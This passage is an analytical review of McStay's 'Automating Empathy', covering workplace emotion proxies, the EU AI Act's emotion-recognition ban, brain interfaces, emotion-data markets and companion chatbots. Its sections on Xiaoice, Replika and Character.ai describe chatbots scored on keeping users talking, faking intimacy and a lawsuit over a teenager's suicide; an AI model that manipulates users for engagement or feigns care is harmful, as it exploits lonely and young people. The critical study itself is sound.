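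A proxy is an indirect sign of what one wants to know. Even without a camera, a courier's app can record how fast he accepts jobs, how hard he brakes and how he words his messages. Software might classify a run of refused jobs as a sign of frustration when he refused them because of a puncture. Soper and the founder of Sensum described the same method in cars, where a company might label a driver aggressive because the engine revs high on a flat, empty road.

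Proxies seem worse than facial coding in that they are harder to contest. An employee can see a camera and object to it, but a courier may never learn that anyone has judged his mood by his braking, particularly if the only effect is that the app offers him fewer jobs.

McStay's verdict on work follows from the book's call to invert both the technology and its deployment. Deployment matters more here because managers decide on pay, shifts and dismissal. The classroom evidence about feigned interest probably applies to workplaces too. Many service workers already have to sound cheerful for customers, and if software scored their voices, they would also have to sound cheerful to score well.

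Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and staff. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that this breached several principles of EU data protection law and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to the bank. The Forum, a think tank on data policy, sees the same reasoning in the ban that the EU later adopted.

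### The EU's ban

The draft AI Act that McStay and Urquhart studied mostly required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition. The final Act is much stricter and prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

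The Act bases the ban on the weak science behind these systems and the imbalance of power between the people who use them and the people being observed. McStay would accept both reasons but put more weight on the second. That is probably wise, because companies may improve the science, but pupils would still have less power than their schools.

The law on emotion recognition in schools is largely in line with McStay's view. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines apply the ban to every type and level of education, including admissions. The Act doesn't list attention as an emotion, but its list is open-ended and, under the guidelines, should be read broadly, so a company would be unwise to rely on the omission.

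McStay's rule covers several things that the ban may miss. The Act's definition of emotion recognition seems to concern individuals, so a company that reports only a class average might fall outside it. The ban also applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics, and the guidelines exclude written text. A tutoring chatbot may therefore infer from a child's typed answers that she is upset. The guidelines also place an online language course outside the ban, as the law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, so a child may have less protection from an app at home than from the same software at school.

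In cars, the law treats a camera that detects drowsiness differently from one that detects emotions. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so the workplace ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover an alarm that monitors a driver's eyelids, even in a lorry. Anger counts as an emotion, but a private car isn't a workplace, so a carmaker may still detect anger there. The law classes such a system as high-risk, which is close to what McStay and Urquhart wanted.

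Because a delivery van is a workplace, an employer who wanted to detect anger in its drivers would have to rely on the safety exception. The guidelines limit this exception to threats to life and health, not property. They also require the employer to show an explicit need and forbid using the data for any other purpose. An enraged van driver is a danger to other people, but the employer would also have to show that software can identify such drivers reliably, which looks difficult on present evidence. A camera that is legal in a driver's own car would therefore probably be illegal in the van she drives for work.

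At work, the ban applies to hiring and to people working from home. The trade magazine HRD, in *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, reports that it also covers emotion inferred from keystrokes. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. An employer cannot avoid the ban by calling its system a wellbeing programme, because the guidelines exclude monitoring stress or burnout from the medical exception.

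Call centres may analyse customers' emotions, but a supervisor who learns that a customer became furious after two minutes also learns something about the employee on the call. The guidelines say only that companies should not track staff and should have sufficient safeguards.

The book and the law differ most on gig work. A courier's app counts as a workplace, since the guidelines include virtual ones. But his messages are text, and the jobs he refuses are probably not biometric data. His braking might qualify as a behavioural characteristic, and a court may have to decide. McStay's definition of automated empathy includes a judgement that the courier is in a bad mood however the platform reached it, and the courier has no reason to care which signal it used.

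In another respect, the law may be stricter than McStay would like, because the ban applies no matter who receives the reading. An inverted system that let call-centre staff pool stress readings their employer couldn't see, for example, could still count as an AI system that infers emotions at work if it took those readings from their voices.

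## Brain interfaces, the sale of emotion data and companion chatbots

Pupils and employees rarely choose the systems that monitor them, but people do choose to wear a headset that reads brain signals, sell data about their moods or confide in a chatbot. The companies involved can therefore answer much of the criticism by pointing out that the user agreed. Companion chatbots don't appear in the table of contents or official summary of *Automating Empathy*. The main source on them is McStay's journal article *Replika in the Metaverse* (2022), which came out while the book was in press.

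### Sensing intention

The ninth chapter of *Automating Empathy* is called "Waveforms of Human Intention: Towards Everyday Neurophenomenology". The waveforms are presumably those of electroencephalography, which uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity as wavy lines. Neurophenomenology, a term from the biologist Francisco Varela, is research that compares brain recordings with people's own careful descriptions of their experience. With the word "everyday", McStay extends the idea beyond the laboratory. According to the book's summary, brain–computer interfaces could affect "multiple aspects of everyday life".

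Sensing an intention can mean detecting what someone is trying to do or predicting a choice she may not have made yet. When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand, software that has learned from her earlier attempts recognises the pattern and moves a cursor left. She intended the movement and can see at once whether the software got it right. Kellmeyer, in *‘Neurorights’*, mentions intended movements but also consumer choices, which future systems might predict by combining brain signals with data about a person's behaviour and life history. A shopper whose headset predicts that she will buy a blue coat may not have decided anything yet. If the shop then shows her the coat and she buys it, it is hard to tell whether the system detected an existing intention or led her to form one.

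Other devices respond to the wearer's mental state, which they decode without any effort on her part. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of a company in the field, coined the term "passive brain–computer interface" for such devices. Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* stresses that decoding a mental state is very different from reading thoughts. Fairclough (2023) describes how software can use such signals to adapt in real time. For example, a flight simulator might become easier when a trainee seems overloaded.

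The trainee agreed to wear the headset, but a device that needs no effort from her doesn't let her choose which of her states it picks up, the way she can choose what to say aloud. Inferring a mental state from a brain signal also has the same weakness as inferring anger from a scowl, since both signs can have other causes. The trainee will find these mistakes harder to catch. If the simulator wrongly classifies her as overloaded, she gets an easier lesson and perhaps comes to believe that she copes badly with pressure.

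Medical uses are much easier to defend. The book has no separate chapter on health, and its summary doesn't mention patients. But *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that within a decade AI will help patients by restoring communication to people who can't speak, letting people who can't move control their surroundings, and continually adjusting electrical stimulation of the brain.

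A decoder that speaks a patient's words for her comes close to meeting McStay's demand for inversion, since she directs it and the output is hers. Her consent is more problematic, because if the alternative is silence, she will probably accept almost any terms, including terms on how the manufacturer may use the recordings.

Stimulation raises the question of mental integrity more directly, because the device changes brain activity as well as measuring it. In the 2022 article, McStay mentions interfaces that might one day produce tastes and smells as part of the "Metaverse", the shared virtual worlds that Meta and other companies were then promoting. He cites the book for the new challenges such technologies pose to mental integrity. If a device adjusts itself from minute to minute, its user cannot approve each change, only the goal and the limits, so it matters a great deal who sets them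 and whether she can switch the device off.

### Paying people for data about their feelings

The tenth chapter is called "Selling Emotions: Moral Limits of Intimate Data Markets", and the book's summary mentions "renewed interest" in letting people sell data about themselves. The idea dates back to at least 1996, when Kenneth Laudon proposed national information markets in which consumers could trade rights over the use of their data.

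The modern version relies on a personal information management system, an app or service where someone stores her data and decides who gets it. Her wristband might send a month of heart-rate readings to the system, and a company that wants to infer her moods from them would have to ask her and pay her. Supporters call the payment a data dividend and argue that it is fairer than the present arrangement, in which companies often take such data and pay nothing.

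The readings go first to the person they describe, which makes selling emotion data look like inversion as well. But once she sells them, an organisation again holds information about her feelings and can act on it. The buyers also know far better than she does what the data is worth.

The phrase "moral limits" comes from the philosopher Michael Sandel, who argues that some things, such as body parts, should not be for sale. His reasons are partly that poor people may sell them out of need and partly that putting a price on some things degrades them. Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2023), in *Blurring the moral limits of data markets*, used a national survey to find out whether UK adults think data about their bodies and emotions should not be for sale either.

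*Methods Description*, a note in the UK Data Service's archive, describes what appears to be the same survey. The researchers began with a poll of 2,065 people about data stores in January 2021. In February they held six online focus groups with 35 people, keeping those aged 18 to 34 apart from those over 65. The groups were willing to sell to some organisations but not others, so the researchers designed a second survey that asked about particular buyers. The polling company Walnut Unlimited put it to 2,070 adults between 29 September and 1 October 2021.

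Respondents said whether they would sell emotion data from their social media posts and wearable devices to the National Health Service for research on mental wellbeing, and whether they would sell it to advertisers. For each buyer, they considered selling the data anonymously and selling it in identifiable form for more money. They also compared three benefits of selling with three concerns on a five-point scale.

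Attitudes varied with the respondent's background, the type of data and the type of buyer. Bakir, Laffer and McStay conclude that Sandel's limits are valuable for protecting the freedoms of people least able to protect their own, such as the poor, but that the context in which an organisation uses the data blurs those limits.

The second conclusion is plausible, since few people would see medical research and advertising as equivalent. But it may confuse whether people would share their data with whether they think it should be paid for. Someone can be happy for the health service to have her data and still think that no money should be involved, much as Britain relies on unpaid blood donors. If identifiable data earns more, as in the survey's terms, people who need money have the strongest reason to give up their anonymity. A hypothetical question probably understates that pressure, because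 it is easy to turn down money that nobody has offered. The survey also ran online, so its respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than the general public.

Nielsen (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the debate should focus on sales. In two experiments, people objected far more to selling data than to selling an ordinary commodity, which may help explain why recent American state laws focus on data sales. But Nielsen argues that data sales as such aren't economically important to businesses. If a company detects a customer's sadness and uses it to sell her something, it hasn't sold any data, so a law about data sales wouldn't apply.

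*A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) proposes a different remedy, a duty like a trustee's, which generally requires someone with power over another person's affairs to put that person's interests first. The duty could restrict how a company uses data about a customer's sadness, whether she sold the data, gave it away or never knew it was collected. This seems to protect people better than paying them for their data, and it would suit companion chatbots particularly well, since their users disclose a great deal and usually get no money for it.

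### How Xiaoice turns a message into a response

McStay's 2022 article examines two companion chatbots, Replika and Xiaoice. Replika had more than 10 million users that year, and its makers market it as a "compassionate and empathetic AI friend". Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 and gave it the persona of an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. It had over 200 million users in Asia.

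Xiaoice's designers have published an account of how it works, which McStay follows step by step. Suppose a man types "She said no again." The system treats this as a query and uses the earlier conversation to fill in what is missing. If he had earlier said he was going to ask his manager for a week off, the "contextualised query" would be something like "My manager has refused my request for leave again."

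The system then builds an "empathy query", a set of labels for the man and his message. The labels cover his apparent intent, the topic, his opinion of it (positive, negative or neutral) and his emotion (one of five options). The system also tracks whether the conversation is moving towards happy or sad. Other labels record his occupation, his personality and his gender, which can only be male or female.

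The system then creates an "empathy response", a similar description of the reply Xiaoice should give, which takes account of the man's profile and keeps Xiaoice in character. These descriptions determine how the system answers him. It draws possible replies from human conversations on the internet and, increasingly, from Xiaoice's own past chats, which supplied 70% of its answers by 2018.

Finally, the system scores a reply from 0 to 2. A reply scores 0 if it lacks empathy and tends to end the conversation, 1 if it is acceptable and will probably keep the conversation going, and 2 if it is empathetic and drives the conversation on. The designers measure success by the number of conversational turns in a session. If the man starts answering "OK" or "Go on", Xiaoice treats this as a sign of boredom and changes the subject.

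The scale treats empathy and a longer conversation as almost the same thing. A good friend might tell the man to go to bed and ring his union in the morning, which would be kind but would end the chat. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, says the chatbot would tell a user who was spending too much time with it to stop and go for a walk. But Replika ranks its possible messages by how likely users are to vote for them, and users don't always vote for good advice.

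These systems are old. Replika's language model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a modern chatbot can write a sympathetic reply without first filling in a form about the user. However, McStay's main objection doesn't depend on whether a chatbot uses such a form.

### Why McStay calls this weak empathy

McStay begins with the strongest argument that chatbots can have empathy. According to "theory-theory", people have no direct access to each other's minds, so they observe public evidence, such as words, behaviour and setting, and form a theory of what the other person is thinking and feeling. If human empathy is just good modelling followed by a suitable response, a chatbot that does both has empathy too, even though it will make mistakes, as people do.

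He also considers mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Some theorists think human empathy works in a similar way. Machines have no neurons, but if the physicist John Wheeler was right that everything physical derives from information, an idea he called "It from Bit", a computer could in principle reproduce the relevant pattern of firing. McStay notes that the evidence for the mirror-neuron theory is inconclusive, and his argument doesn't depend on the theory being false.

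McStay's own argument starts from Adam Smith, who saw "fellow-feeling" as the basis of morality. McStay holds that being aware of what someone is going through makes us partly responsible for them. He also draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason as well as feeling requires respect for others, and on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that people become more fully human through their relationships. A system that recognises a person's state and responds appropriately has only weak empathy, because it has no responsibility for that person.

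McStay's example of a sadist shows why he doesn't think the loss is one of accuracy. A sadist may know exactly how much pain his victim is in and use that knowledge to hurt her. Reading her more accurately would make him worse. Conversely, a friend who sits with someone after a funeral may misjudge what she is feeling and still treat her well.

The argument is convincing about what accuracy cannot provide, but less convincing when McStay ties responsibility to the experience of being present with another person. A volunteer on a crisis line may be tired, follow a script and feel very little, but she still has to call an ambulance when a caller needs one, and others can hold her to account if she doesn't. Her responsibility comes from her role, so a company that offers companionship to lonely people could have a similar responsibility even if its chatbot feels nothing.

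The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested an "Ubuntu robot" that would serve the interests of families and communities. McStay agrees that well-designed companions could support such aims, but he says that a chatbot would still "effectively be a liar because the intimacy *is* faked".

### Whether users benefit

McStay concludes that there is "*some*" evidence of improved wellbeing from companion chatbots. In one study he cites, with 98 participants, people who disclosed their feelings to what they took to be a chatbot benefited as much as those who disclosed them to a human partner. In another, 18 Replika users described the chatbot as accepting and non-judgmental, and said their friendships with it deepened as they came to trust it. A third, with 14 users, reported therapeutic potential but warned of addiction and harm to relationships with other people.

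That is a fair reading of small studies from 2018 to 2022. The interviews with existing users are particularly likely to give too positive a picture of Replika, because people who disliked it had probably stopped using it. None of the studies could show whether using a companion chatbot for years makes people more or less lonely.

An analysis of Replika reviews complicates the charge of lying. Users seemed to trust Replika more because they knew it wasn't human, and so could speak without fear of judgement or retaliation. People who confide in a program for that reason are hardly deceived about what it is. They may still be mistaken about whose interests it serves, and this is the stronger part of McStay's case. Users have to disclose things about themselves to get the benefits, and the company needs the same disclosures to keep its product running, so even real benefits can give it a way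 to exploit people. Muldoon and Parke (2025) go further in *Cruel companionship* and argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

How much a companion chatbot benefits someone also depends on what other support they have. Kuyda says there are too many lonely people for other people to help, so only technology can solve the problem. Weak empathy may well be better than none for someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call, but that doesn't justify designing the product to keep them talking for hours.

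### Character.ai and teenage users

In *Move fast and break people*, Bakir and McStay (2025) extend the argument to Character.ai, a platform where users talk to AI-generated characters, from fictional figures to versions of real people. They assess its design and the first US civil lawsuit against it, filed in 2024 after a teenage user's suicide. One ethical problem they identify is the difficulty of separating roleplay from real life.

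The earlier account of Xiaoice helps explain why this is hard. Designers want a companion to keep a stable personality, and on a roleplay platform staying in character is much of the appeal. If a teenager writes that he wants to "go away for ever", he may be speaking as his character or about himself. A human playing the other part would probably stop and ask. McStay has this kind of responsibility in mind, and a company can at least imitate it by making the character drop the role when a message suggests danger.

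The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and one death can't show how often companion chatbots harm people. Some commentators think blaming the companies is a moral panic. A company that offers roleplay to teenagers can still expect some of them to be in real distress, so the design problem exists whatever caused this death.

Consent is also weaker with teenagers than with adults. McStay and Bakir's 2026 report for the Emotional AI Lab is titled *Do AI Companions Understand? Most UK Teens Say Yes*. The teenagers are right if "understand" means working out what someone is saying and how she probably feels. Current chatbots often do this, and McStay's idea of weak empathy allows for it. It would be more worrying if the teenagers meant that the companion cares what happens to them, because they would then be relying on a responsibility that perhaps nobody has accepted.

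### What standards ask, and what they cannot enforce

McStay has tried to address these problems partly through soft law, meaning standards and guidance that are not legally binding. The engineering body IEEE has published two documents on what it calls "emulated empathy", a term that avoids suggesting that the machine feels anything. According to the Emotional AI Lab, Ben Bland chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014-2024, which covers autonomous and intelligent systems in general. McStay chaired the group behind IEEE 7014.1-2026, which covers general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user.

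In both documents, IEEE asks developers to treat emulated empathy as an ethical matter in its own right. The 2024 document is a standard, which in IEEE's usage means that developers who claim to follow it must meet its requirements. The 2026 document is a recommended practice, which sets out what IEEE would prefer developers to do.

McStay's criticisms of Replika and Xiaoice suggest that a careful developer of companions would judge the product by something other than the length of conversations, limit what the company does with users' disclosures, and make sure that a character can step out of its role. It is less clear how much pretence the developer should allow. In 2022 McStay called the chatbot a liar, but his 2024 talk on the draft of the second document was titled "When is Deception OK?", which suggests that he now thinks some pretence may be acceptable.

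Soft law can cover products that largely escape the EU's restrictions on emotion recognition, such as a companion chatbot that infers despair from typed words. McStay and Bakir's 2025 paper *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* is about a "governance gap" in this area. The phrase "unintentional empathy" fits general-purpose chatbots well, since they respond to people's feelings even when they weren't designed as companions. Standards groups can also usually revise their guidance faster than parliaments can amend statutes.

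But IEEE cannot fine a company, inspect its servers, make a developer adopt either document or compensate a family. Another of McStay's 2025 papers has the subtitle *Can Risks be Countered by a Soft-law Standard?*, and the answer probably depends on what compliance costs. A company may happily add a notice that its chatbot is a machine. If it makes its money from long conversations, it has much less reason to accept a rule that shortens them, which is the rule lonely users need most. A legislature could give such a rule legal force by writing it into law, or a court could do so by treating the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.
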